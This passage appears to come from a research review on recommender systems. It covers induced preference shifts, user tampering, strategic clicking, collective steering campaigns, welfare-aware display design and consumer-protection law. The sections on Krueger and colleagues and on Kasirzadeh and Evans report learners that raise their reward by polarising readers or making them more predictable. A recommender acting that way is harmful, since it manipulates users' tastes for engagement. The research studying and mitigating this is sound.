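In these models, the user's tastes may conflict but do not change. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system has shown her. A recommender that earns rewards over weeks or months may gain by causing such a shift, since some tastes are easier to serve than others.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It can do the latter by changing users' interests or by driving the unpredictable ones away. A learner that optimises only its next prediction has no incentive to make users more predictable, but Krueger and colleagues showed that the training method can create one, even if the scoring stays the same.

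Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One earns half a point more now, and the other raises the next round's reward by a full point. The second represents changing the user for later reward. They trained learners to maximise only the current round's reward, and simple learners took the immediate half point, as intended. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often switched to the long-term action, because the learners that had raised their own later rewards scored best and were copied.

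In a simulated news site, the same method predicted clicks more accurately but also changed readers' interests faster and further. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing a story on a topic always raised interest in that topic by design, so the experiment tests what a learner does with that effect, not whether the effect exists. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple games but not on the news site.

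### A simulated recommender that polarises its readers

A recommender might show people posts they dislike because this can increase their total clicks. In an invented example, a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and the recommender has thirty posts to show her. If all thirty are left-wing, the expected total is 12 clicks. But if each right-wing post annoys her enough to raise her click rate on left-wing posts by five percentage points, up to a limit of 75%, then showing seven right-wing posts followed by twenty-three left-wing ones would bring in about 18. A recommender that maximised only the chance of the next click would not show her the right-wing posts, because she is less likely to click on them.

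Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation along these lines and trained a recommender in it using Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing readers, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the thirty posts testing their tastes, then showed mostly right-wing posts for the second quarter and left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists in the simulation didn't react this way, and the recommender showed them posts they liked.

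Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering* and distinguish a system that could learn it from one that has. Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can influence what users want and can increase its reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" it if at least some of its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' tastes.

The tampering added very little to the recommender's reward. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had drawn the most clicks per post, earned a similar reward. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side and polarise the reader by accident. Still, the Q-learner repeatedly learned the manipulative policy when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

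An obvious remedy is to record a user's tastes at the start and reward the recommender for serving those. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on her old tastes.

### Estimating a preference shift before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that a company should predict how a new recommender will change users' tastes before releasing it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how a user would respond over time. At each step, the model estimates the user's current tastes, the new recommender offers her a list, and the model predicts her choice, which is added to her history for the next step. The method requires an assumption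 about how tastes lead to choices, because tastes can't be observed directly.

The company then needs to judge whether a predicted change is a bad one. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a "safe" alternative, such as the tastes she would have developed with a random feed, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They add up, over all the items she chooses,

value to her with her new tastes − value to her with the safe tastes

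Suppose a recommender leads a user to watch ten gossip videos. Each is worth 5 to her now, but would have been worth 2 if a random feed had shaped her tastes instead. The total gap is 10 × (5 − 2) = 30. An ordinary engagement score would count ten successful recommendations but would not measure this gap.

In simulations, a recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed everyone's tastes towards the same point. One trained only for the next click did so less strongly, so a shorter horizon reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. On a measure based on this gap, Carroll and colleagues rated the long-run recommender 35% worse than the short-run one. The short-run one was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for the gap, which still generated engagement.

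The weakness of this approach is that comparing against the safe alternative can penalise changes that users welcome. If a recommendation leads someone to discover jazz and love it, the penalty treats that as a departure from their natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will flag some harmless changes and suggest using it to decide which recommenders need a closer look.

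### Do real feeds change what people want?

The best field evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

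Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on partisanship.

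Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because people had already started following new accounts. Nature Asia notes that users on the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts. This could also explain why, as Bocconi University recounts, an experiment with Meta during the 2020 American election found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The participants had been using the algorithm for years, so any change may have happened long before the experiment.

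The study shows that a real feed can cause a preference shift, since a change in someone's policy priorities is one. It doesn't show user tampering. Showing that would require evidence that X's algorithm picked posts for their effect on what users would click later. The algorithm displayed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, but it could have done so just because the posts it promoted drew more engagement at the time. The experiment also doesn't establish whether anyone was worse off, since people can change their minds for good reasons.

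Evidence based on clicks is harder to interpret than these survey answers, because users learn from the recommendations while the recommender is learning from their behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a randomised experiment that tracks this feedback loop on a major short-video platform. The platform temporarily promotes some content, and by the time the promotion ends, the recommender may have updated on users' responses. If a user is still watching more cookery videos a month later, she may have developed a taste for them, or the recommender may be showing her more of them because of how she responded to the promotion.

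### What personalised recommendations are worth

Recommenders also help people find things they like in catalogues too large to search. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much less Netflix's users would watch if it replaced its recommender with something simpler. They fitted a model of viewing choices to records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles, and checked its predictions against an experiment that randomly changed which kinds of title the site promoted.

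| Replacement for the current recommender | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Most of the extra viewing that recommendations produce comes from matching titles to the right people rather than from exposure alone. Showing a title to an average user triples the chance that she watches it. But when Zielnicki and colleagues compared people who were recommended a title with average users who weren't, they found that targeting accounted for about six times as much of the gap in viewing as exposure did.

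But these figures measure engagement. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, argue that members who watch more are more likely to keep their subscriptions, and that this should partly reflect how well off they are, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. They also cite several studies in which personalised recommendations increased consumption compared with a non-personalised alternative, including a 2024 study at the online retailer Wayfair by Donnelly and colleagues. Higher consumption doesn't show whether users are better off either. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, a well-targeted title might suit system 2, or it might be the one most likely to hook system 1.

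A second Netflix study comes closer to measuring whether users benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared users whose recommender Netflix had frozen with users who received every improvement over 60 days in early 2025. The experiment covered more than 8.5 million subscribers. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles watched by 1.2%.

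Aridor and colleagues then checked whether people liked what they watched. Users "completed" 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, though the loosest definition of completion required only fifteen minutes of a film. The average title was about as good a match as before. The shares of titles that users watched for at least thirty minutes and that they rated positively fell slightly, and several other measures showed no clear change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the declines came from titles that people would not otherwise have started.

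This is good evidence against the most pessimistic account, in which a better recommender only gets people to start more things they dislike. But it compares titles only with other titles. Whether the extra viewing made a viewer better off also depends on W, the value of what she would otherwise have done with the time, and neither Netflix study measures W.

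## How users change their behaviour to steer the system

A user may skip a cat video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a feed full of cats. She knows what the video offers but gives it up to get better recommendations later. A user who sees a feature bundle for a hotel, by contrast, declines because the listing suggests that the hotel is bad.

Suppose a user is deciding whether to watch a cat video that is worth 2 to her. If she watches it, the app will fill the next ten places in her feed with cat videos, worth only 1 each because she soon tires of them. If she skips it, she will get ten varied videos worth 1.5 each. Watching brings a total of 12 and skipping brings 15, so she skips. If she were going to see only two more videos after this one before deleting the app, watching would bring 4 and skipping 3, so she would watch. And if she believes that the app counts likes but not viewing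 time, she can watch the video without liking it and still expect the varied videos, for a total of 17.

If users click strategically, their behaviour should therefore depend on how they think the algorithm works and on whether they expect any later recommendations.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built and a simplified version of the model in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

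Cen and colleagues told a random half of the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study would use their behaviour to learn what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave a third group no such information. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

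| What participants heard | Compared with | Average difference per session |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm attends to likes and dislikes | No information | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| The algorithm attends to listening time | No information | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| Personalised recommendations will follow | No recommendations will follow | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more other clicks on the player |

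People who thought likes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. The drop in the second group is more revealing because its instructions didn't mention likes. It suggests that people normally use likes partly to influence the algorithm, and use them less when they think it tracks something else. The second group also seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

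Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about how the algorithm learns affected participants less when they expected no recommendations. This fits the theory poorly, because those participants had nothing to gain by steering the algorithm. Some may have been trying to help the researchers, or following habits from Spotify. The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence of strategic clicking, because the promise gave people a reason to steer the algorithm without suggesting how. But some of the people promised recommendations may have just paid more attention because they were getting something in return.

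Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms elsewhere or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree.

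Participants described a range of tactics. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several YouTube accounts, and one liked and disliked videos almost perversely so that YouTube couldn't pigeonhole them. The experiment didn't measure whether any of these tactics improved recommendations.

### Why minority users exaggerate their tastes

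Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that about 60% did something to shape their feeds. To do this, 21% made sure to watch the kind of video they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. If TikTok had a private mode in which viewing didn't affect recommendations, 28 of the 100 said they would watch different things, including videos they currently avoid so as not to "clog" the feed. The respondents came from a site for paid online tasks and were older than TikTok's typical users.

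Haupt and colleagues model this behaviour as a *signalling game*, in which one side knows something and its actions affect what the other side infers. The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. It then shows each new user a mixture of videos and records what she watches (the *cold start*). Finally, it uses this record to recommend videos it infers she likes. Watching a video she likes is worth 1 to her, watching one she dislikes is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. The platform and its users want the same outcome in this model, so any harm comes from the signalling rather than from a conflict over engagement.

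Their worked example contains an error, because its formula makes the minority more than half of all users. A simpler, invented example shows the same forces. An app has 60 football fans and 40 birdwatchers, and shows each user one bird video and one comedy clip. Football fans never enjoy the bird video, but 90% of them enjoy the comedy. Birdwatchers have a 50% chance of enjoying each. The app then fills each user's feed with either football or birds, and a bird feed is worth 5 to a birdwatcher.

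If everyone watches only what they enjoy, the app can interpret the records as follows:

| What the user watched | Football fans | Birdwatchers | Feed the app gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird video, with or without the comedy | 0 | 20 | Birds |
| Only the comedy | 54 | 10 | Football |
| Neither | 6 | 10 | Birds |

The system shows football to a quarter of the birdwatchers because they found the bird video dull and the comedy funny. A birdwatcher can avoid this by watching the bird video even if it bores her, or by skipping the comedy even if it is funny. The table shows what each policy is worth to her.

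| What she does | What the other birdwatchers do | Enjoyment in the cold start | Chance of the right feed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches what she enjoys | Watch what they enjoy | 1.0 | 75% | 4.75 |
| Always watches the bird video | Watch what they enjoy | 0.5 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Never watches the comedy | Watch what they enjoy | 0.5 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Always watches the bird video | Always watch the bird video | 0.5 | 100% | 5.5 |
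| Watches what she enjoys | Always watch the bird video | 1.0 | 50% | 3.5 |

In the last row, only football fans and the honest birdwatcher skip the bird video, so the app gives football to anyone who skips it. The other birdwatchers' exaggeration has cut her total from 4.75 to 3.5. In a related result, Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, a strategic user would do at least as well if the rest of her group stopped distorting their behaviour.

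Birdwatchers who exaggerate give up half a unit of enjoyment, and those who don't are more likely to get the wrong feed. Football fans, however, do better than before, because the six who watched neither video now get football without doing anything. The birdwatchers also look more single-minded than they are. The app records them watching every bird video it offers, but they enjoy only half of all bird videos and like comedy just as much.

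Haupt and colleagues show that a platform that correctly anticipates strategic behaviour would serve users at least as well overall as one that takes their records at face value. That is hard without data on what users truly like, so they suggest three simpler remedies, each with a drawback. The platform could treat minorities as larger than they appear in the data, but it would then misjudge more of the majority. It could promise to ignore some viewing, such as the comedy clip, so that users can watch it freely, but it would lose a useful clue. Or it could change what it shows in the cold start. With two bird videos instead of one, an honest birdwatcher would have a 75% chance of finding at least one she enjoyed, but football fans would have to skip another video they dislike.

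### How platforms can misread strategic clicks

Strategic clicks can lead a company to choose the worse of two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might get more likes because users dislike its suggestions and are trying to steer it elsewhere. For example, punk fans with a poor recommender might click "like" on five mediocre punk songs a week in the hope of hearing better ones. With a good recommender, they might click "like" on only three, because they no longer need to steer. A company that compared the two by likes would keep the poor recommender.

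Any measure of satisfaction that includes likes has this weakness, including the one Google used to test video thumbnails. In the music-player experiment, a change of wording raised the combined number of likes and dislikes by about 80%, with no change in how the player chose songs. A rumour about how an algorithm works could have a similar effect on a real platform's data.

### Clicking less to protect one's opinions

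A user may also click less because she is worried about how the content will change her. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model someone who wants to enjoy what she reads without moving far from her original opinion. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Let x₀ be her original opinion, x her current one and u the opinion in the recommended article. Her next opinion is

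αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u if she clicks

(αx₀ + βx) / (α + β) if she doesn't

The weights α and β determine how strongly her original and current opinions anchor her views. If she doesn't click, her opinion drifts back towards its starting point.

Suppose her opinion starts at −1 and the platform keeps recommending articles at +1. The table uses the weights from Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's simulations (α = 0.25, β = 0.2) and a value of 1 for each click. Her utility gives equal weight to her average enjoyment and to staying near her original opinion.

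| Clicking policy | Long-run opinion | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always click | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Click less and less, then stop | −1 | 0 |
| Cut back until her opinion stays within 0.1 of where it began | −0.99 | +0.12 |

The adaptive policy in the last row does best here, but that depends on how much she cares about keeping her opinion. If enjoyment made up more than about 58% of her utility, always clicking would also give her a positive result, and if its share were large enough, no other policy could beat always clicking.

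The adaptive policy also looks better than it should because the model records her opinion only at the end of each block of eight steps. She ends up clicking twice per block, which moves her opinion from about −1 to +0.32, and six steps without clicking bring it almost all the way back. The experiment on X suggests that real opinions are unlikely to recover so quickly, since switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect comparable to switching it on.

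### What steering costs an impulsive user

Someone who knows what she wants may still struggle to steer a platform if she finds its content hard to leave. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies this using the two-system model of the user, in which the reflective self chooses whether to start an item and the impulsive self chooses how long to stay. An algorithm that maximises engagement can offer her a tempting item that she spends longer on or a better item that she values more. If she starts the tempting item every time, offering the better one would not increase engagement.

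She can change this by refusing the tempting item. Let it be worth r₁ to her and the better item r₂. In the hardest case Shirali considers, most other users' behaviour pushes the algorithm towards tempting content, but a single refusal is enough to reveal that she is different. She loses r₁ once and gains r₂ − r₁ at every later step. If each step matters to her γ times as much as the one before, refusing pays when γr₂ is greater than r₁. Shirali writes this as a condition on how far ahead she looks:

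1 / (1 − γ) > r₂ / (r₂ − r₁)

If the tempting item is worth 4 to a user and the better one 5, she has to look more than five steps ahead to pass up the tempting one. If the tempting item is worth 4.9, she has to look more than fifty steps ahead, though she also has much less to gain. A less patient user takes the tempting item every time and keeps getting it. If enough other users share her tastes, the algorithm can offer the better item from the start, without her having to teach it.

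Shirali finds that a button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose the tempting item holds a user's attention twice as long as the better one, and the effort of pressing the button is 0.5. She can press it whenever the tempting item appears and still watch that item almost half the time. The planning horizon she needs to steer the algorithm falls from five steps to 3.5. These figures assume that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves. A real algorithm would probably need more than one refusal, so steering it would take more effort.

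### Groups that amplify content together

Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which infers what one person likes from what similar people do, so users can also change each other's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided something to influence what others would see. Some users do this in organised groups. Readers on TikTok, for example, have campaigned to engage more with posts about marginalised authors.

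In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the recommender has a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. It can't learn every detail, so it keeps only the strongest patterns, as measured by numbers called singular values. A small group with unusual tastes produces a weak pattern. If the recommender drops that pattern, it shows the group popular items they don't want.

An invented example shows when a campaign can help. A site has 100 popular books, each with 50 readers who rate it 5 and rate nothing else. Ten other readers give a 5 to one niche book. When groups of readers don't overlap, a pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is about 35 for each popular book and 16 for the niche one. If the recommender drops patterns with a strength below 20, it will recommend popular books to the ten readers.

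Now fifty readers of popular books each give the niche book a 3. If they have fifty different favourites, the strength of the niche pattern rises to about 26, and the recommender shows the ten readers the niche book. If all fifty have the same favourite, the campaign fails because the same people rated both that book and the niche book, and the recommender mostly treats the two books as a single taste. The separate niche pattern that remains has a strength of only 13, so the recommender drops it and shows the ten readers the popular book.

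Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign works under conditions that rule out this kind of failure. The added ratings must be high enough to lift the niche pattern above the cutoff, and the participants' favourites mustn't be too concentrated on the same popular items. Participants must also rate the niche item below their favourites so that their own recommendations don't change.

Fedorova and colleagues simulated a campaign to promote niche authors, using reading records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to choose which two of four new young-adult books a reader would add to her shelf. Without the campaign, for ten niche authors competing with popular ones, the model recommended the right book to interested readers between 7% and 58% of the time. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books added one of the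 niche books and engaged with an earlier book by one of the niche authors. The success rates rose to between 90% and 100%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the test included only 10 to 26 interested readers per author. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work too, but didn't test them because retraining the models took a lot of computing power.

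The platform also benefits, because its recommendations become more accurate and the extra ratings count as engagement, even though the participants don't care for the item. A campaign that users intend as a protest may therefore give the company little reason to change its algorithm.

### Telling the platform directly

In the birdwatching example, a user who could tell the app that she wanted birds would be better off than under any of the clicking policies. She could watch only what she enjoyed in the cold start and still get the right feed, for a total of 6. Haupt and colleagues likewise argue that explicit feedback spares users from choosing between enjoying something now and getting better recommendations later.

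Large platforms have begun to offer such controls. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its feed of short videos. According to AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025), the feature lists the topics that Instagram infers from a user's viewing history that she is interested in, and lets her ask for more or less of each. Leib and Dunn report in *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that the company uses AI to produce the list. Instagram later extended the feature to the Explore feed and then to the main feed, according to Social Media Today.

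TikTok already had a similar tool, "Manage Topics". It offers only about a dozen generic categories, whereas Instagram's users can type in their own topics, according to *Instagram’s new ‘Your Algorithm’ tool gives you more control over the Reels*. Neither tool lets users express everything they might want. If a user asks for more cookery, the platform still chooses which cookery videos she sees, and it can choose the ones that are hardest to stop watching.

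Meta, which owns Instagram, says that recommendations adjust in real time, but the outside evidence on its topic control is anecdotal. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to respond. The first clip was labelled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing, which illustrates how a topic control is limited by the accuracy of the system that labels the videos.

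*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested TikTok's controls more systematically, using automated accounts to measure what happens when a user tells TikTok that she isn't interested in a topic. It suggests that this can change the feed by a statistically significant amount, but less than people expect. The accounts rejected a single topic more persistently than most people would, which may exaggerate the effect. But they didn't start watching something else instead, as a real user might, which could make the effect look smaller.

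Such results may soon go out of date because TikTok can change how much weight it gives to these controls. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier tests of the platform were hard to reproduce and quickly became outdated. It also notes that likes and follows often affect recommendations more than viewing time does, though viewing time is still a strong signal. A user who rejects a topic but keeps watching videos about it may therefore be undermining her own request.

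## Representations and tools designed to serve the user

A site that can learn which three attributes of a room to show to win bookings could also learn which three would benefit guests most, if it could estimate that benefit. Nahum and colleagues propose a way to estimate it for holiday-rental sites and similar marketplaces, and use the estimate instead of clicks to decide what the site shows.

### Steering people away from the same home

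In this model, there is one of each home and each user wants one home. The platform shows the same k attributes for every home. Each user adds up what the attributes she sees are worth to her, subtracts the price, and chooses the home with the highest result, or none if no result is above zero. If several users choose the same home, one gets it at random and the others get nothing. Welfare is the total true value of the homes users get, including the value of attributes they didn't see.

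Suppose home A has a sea view and a balcony, while home B is quiet and has a desk. Both cost 0.3, and two users value them as follows.

| | Sea view | Balcony | Quiet | Desk | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second user | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the site shows sea views and balconies, home B looks worthless and both users choose A. Each has an even chance of getting it, so expected welfare is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, and B stays empty. If the site shows sea views and quiet instead, the first user still chooses A, but the second sees a value of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, so chooses B. Welfare is then 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Showing everything might not achieve this, because the second user would value the two homes equally and could still choose A.

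A real platform doesn't know these values. It knows the prices and can predict which homes people will choose, so Nahum and colleagues replace welfare with

(total price of the homes users choose) − (number of surplus users at each home, added up)

In the example, this comes to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 when both users choose A, and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 when they split. Both figures are below the true welfare, but they rank the two displays correctly. The price is a cautious estimate of what a chosen home is worth, because nobody chooses a home that looks worth less than its price. The second term is also cautious. No home is worth more than 1 to anyone, so each surplus user reduces welfare by at most 1.

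The platform varies the display and records what people choose. It trains a model on those choices to predict what people would choose under other displays, then searches for the set of attributes with the best predicted result.

### Why no home can look better than it is

The price is a safe estimate only if the platform can't oversell a home. Overselling is impossible in the model because of the assumptions mentioned earlier, that no attribute lowers a home's value and that users count only the attributes they see.

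This guarantee would fail if home A also had street noise worth −0.6 to the second user. She would see a sea view and a balcony together worth 0.7, pay 0.3, and get a home worth 0.1. The platform's formula would still count her choice as worth at least 0.3.

Nahum and colleagues partly relax the assumption in an extra test, in which users assume a home is average on anything they can't see. A noisy home can then look better than it is, because a guest assumes it is about as quiet as the others. The method still performed well in these synthetic markets, though its estimate was no longer guaranteed to fall below the true welfare.

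Showing the same attributes for every home also gives users some protection, as a single layout probably did for Shift's car buyers. If every listing has a slot for noise, a guest can infer from an empty slot that the home is quiet, much as they could from a certificate of "no road noise".

### Does spreading people out make them better off?

A platform could fill every home by sending people to places they dislike. Nahum and colleagues prove that more bookings always bring more welfare if the values people place on homes are all close enough together. This condition is demanding, because with twenty homes, the highest value anyone places on any home can be at most about 5% above the lowest. They also give conditions that depend on the display, which, broadly, should show attributes on which tastes or homes differ and hide those that make little difference to people's choices.

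A test of the method used MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings from about 1,000 people, to estimate each film's score on 12 underlying traits and how much each person cared about each trait. In simulated markets where 20 people competed for 20 films, the method came close to the welfare achieved by a benchmark with access to everyone's true values. Its advantage over a random display was largest when it showed about eight of the 12 traits.

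Displays built from the traits that best predicted prices or choices did worse, mostly because fewer people ended up with a film. A test with restaurant ratings from Yelp gave similar results.

The ratings are real, but the choices are simulated using the model's own rules. Any number of users can also choose the same film, and the traits are mathematical summaries that a platform couldn't name in a listing. The experiment therefore can't show how real guests would respond. The method also doesn't prevent a company from using it for aims other than serving users, as Nahum and colleagues acknowledge.

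### Giving more weight to behaviour that reveals value

Prices offer no guidance on a video site where everything is free. These sites usually rank items by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, such as clicks, likes and viewing time, and staff choose the weights. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, for example, it gave each of them, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Its staff later found that the extra weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation and toxic content.

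Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out which weights would serve users best. They call a behaviour *value-faithful* if people do it much more with an item they value than with one they don't. But predictions of some behaviours are noisier than others, often because the behaviour is rare. In their model, two producers compete for the top position, and the weights most likely to put the better item first are proportional to

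value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose saving a video is three times as faithful to what the user values as clicking on it (0.6 against 0.2), but predictions of saves have six times the variance (0.6 against 0.1). Clicks should then get twice the weight of saves, because faithfulness divided by variance is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 for clicks and 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 for saves.

| What the site ranks by | Chance that the better video comes first |
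|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 67% |
| Saves alone | 71% |
| Both, weighted by value-faithfulness | 73% |
| Both, weighted by value-faithfulness divided by variance | 76% |

A site that ignored clicks because they reveal little about value would therefore do worse than one that used them with care.

Producers can also manipulate some behaviours more easily than others, for example by writing clickbait titles. In this model, that makes no difference to users, because both producers put in the same effort and their efforts cancel out. This result assumes that the tricks leave the item itself unchanged. But in Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait and quality, users dislike the tricks themselves, so they would have good reason to want weights that are hard to game.

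Milli and colleagues tested their formula on 2017 data from a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They took the "love" reaction as their standard of value and measured the value-faithfulness of the other reactions by how closely each correlated with "love". They calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. By this standard, the ranking produced more value than rankings based on Facebook's actual weights or on weights that ignored noise. The top links also included less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, although the formula was not designed to achieve either.

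No Facebook user saw these rankings, so the test can't show how people or publishers would react to them. The standard is also crude, because a warning about a dangerous product could be very useful to readers and get hardly any "love". And once people learn that a reaction counts for more, they may use it to steer their feeds, as listeners did with likes in the music-player experiment.

The formula ranks items, but a platform could use the same weights as the reward for a system that picks thumbnails. That system would favour a thumbnail that led to saves over one that led only to clicks, to the extent that it could predict saves.

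### Laws that put facts on the screen

A platform that gives up engagement to serve its users may lose business to one that doesn't, as StubHub seems to have found when it showed fees upfront. A law can remove that disadvantage by applying to every competitor.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on unfair or deceptive fees took effect in May 2025. It covers tickets for live events and short-term lodging, including hotels and holiday rentals. Any business that shows a price for these must show the total, with all mandatory fees, more prominently than other prices. It can leave out taxes and optional extras until later. Because a listing can't omit the total price, a user can safely set "under $200 a night before tax" as a condition. But the rule covers only the price, so a hotel can still omit other facts that matter to the user, such as a bar downstairs.

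The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a more general approach, banning online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users (Article 25). However, *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the ban doesn't apply to practices already covered by data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which can treat even true information as misleading. A listing that wins a booking by leaving out street noise would probably fall under that directive, so Article 25 adds little protection against it.

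The same Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest ones must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. These provisions mainly affect which items a user sees. If she turns profiling off, she may get a different list of hotels, but the platform can still describe each one by its three most attractive features.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would ban all traders, not just platforms, from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. The proposal would also replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that has the same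 substance but applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission needs this change to enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The European Parliament and the member states must still discuss and approve the proposed Digital Fairness Act, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*. It would apply twelve months after entering into force.

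Of these laws, the proposed Act comes closest to covering the selection of true facts. It also addresses addictive design, the separate problem of content that leaves users wanting more. But the Act may be hard to apply to a hotel listing that shows a balcony and leaves out the noise. An authority can't tell from that page alone whether the platform chose the balcony because it wins bookings or because most guests ask about balconies. The authority would need to know what the platform shows for many hotels and how its software chooses what to show.

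The proposal also relies partly on disclosure, and would require influencers to label each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Labels on sponsored books did little to make a persuasive chatbot less effective, but labels may work better when the whole post is an advertisement.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would adequately protect people when AI agents shop for them.

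### Agents that read the full description

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for products, compares them and sometimes buys them for a user. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes how quickly companies are building such services. Amazon's services now cover more than 100 million products from outside sellers, and its agent can buy tens of millions of them at a customer's request.

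An agent can read all three hundred attributes of a hotel because small screens and short attention spans don't limit it. If it also knows what the user values, it can judge the full item directly, and she no longer needs feature bundles. It can book the quiet hotel with a balcony and a sea view and decline the noisy one with the same two features. No choice rule could do this when the platform chose what to show.

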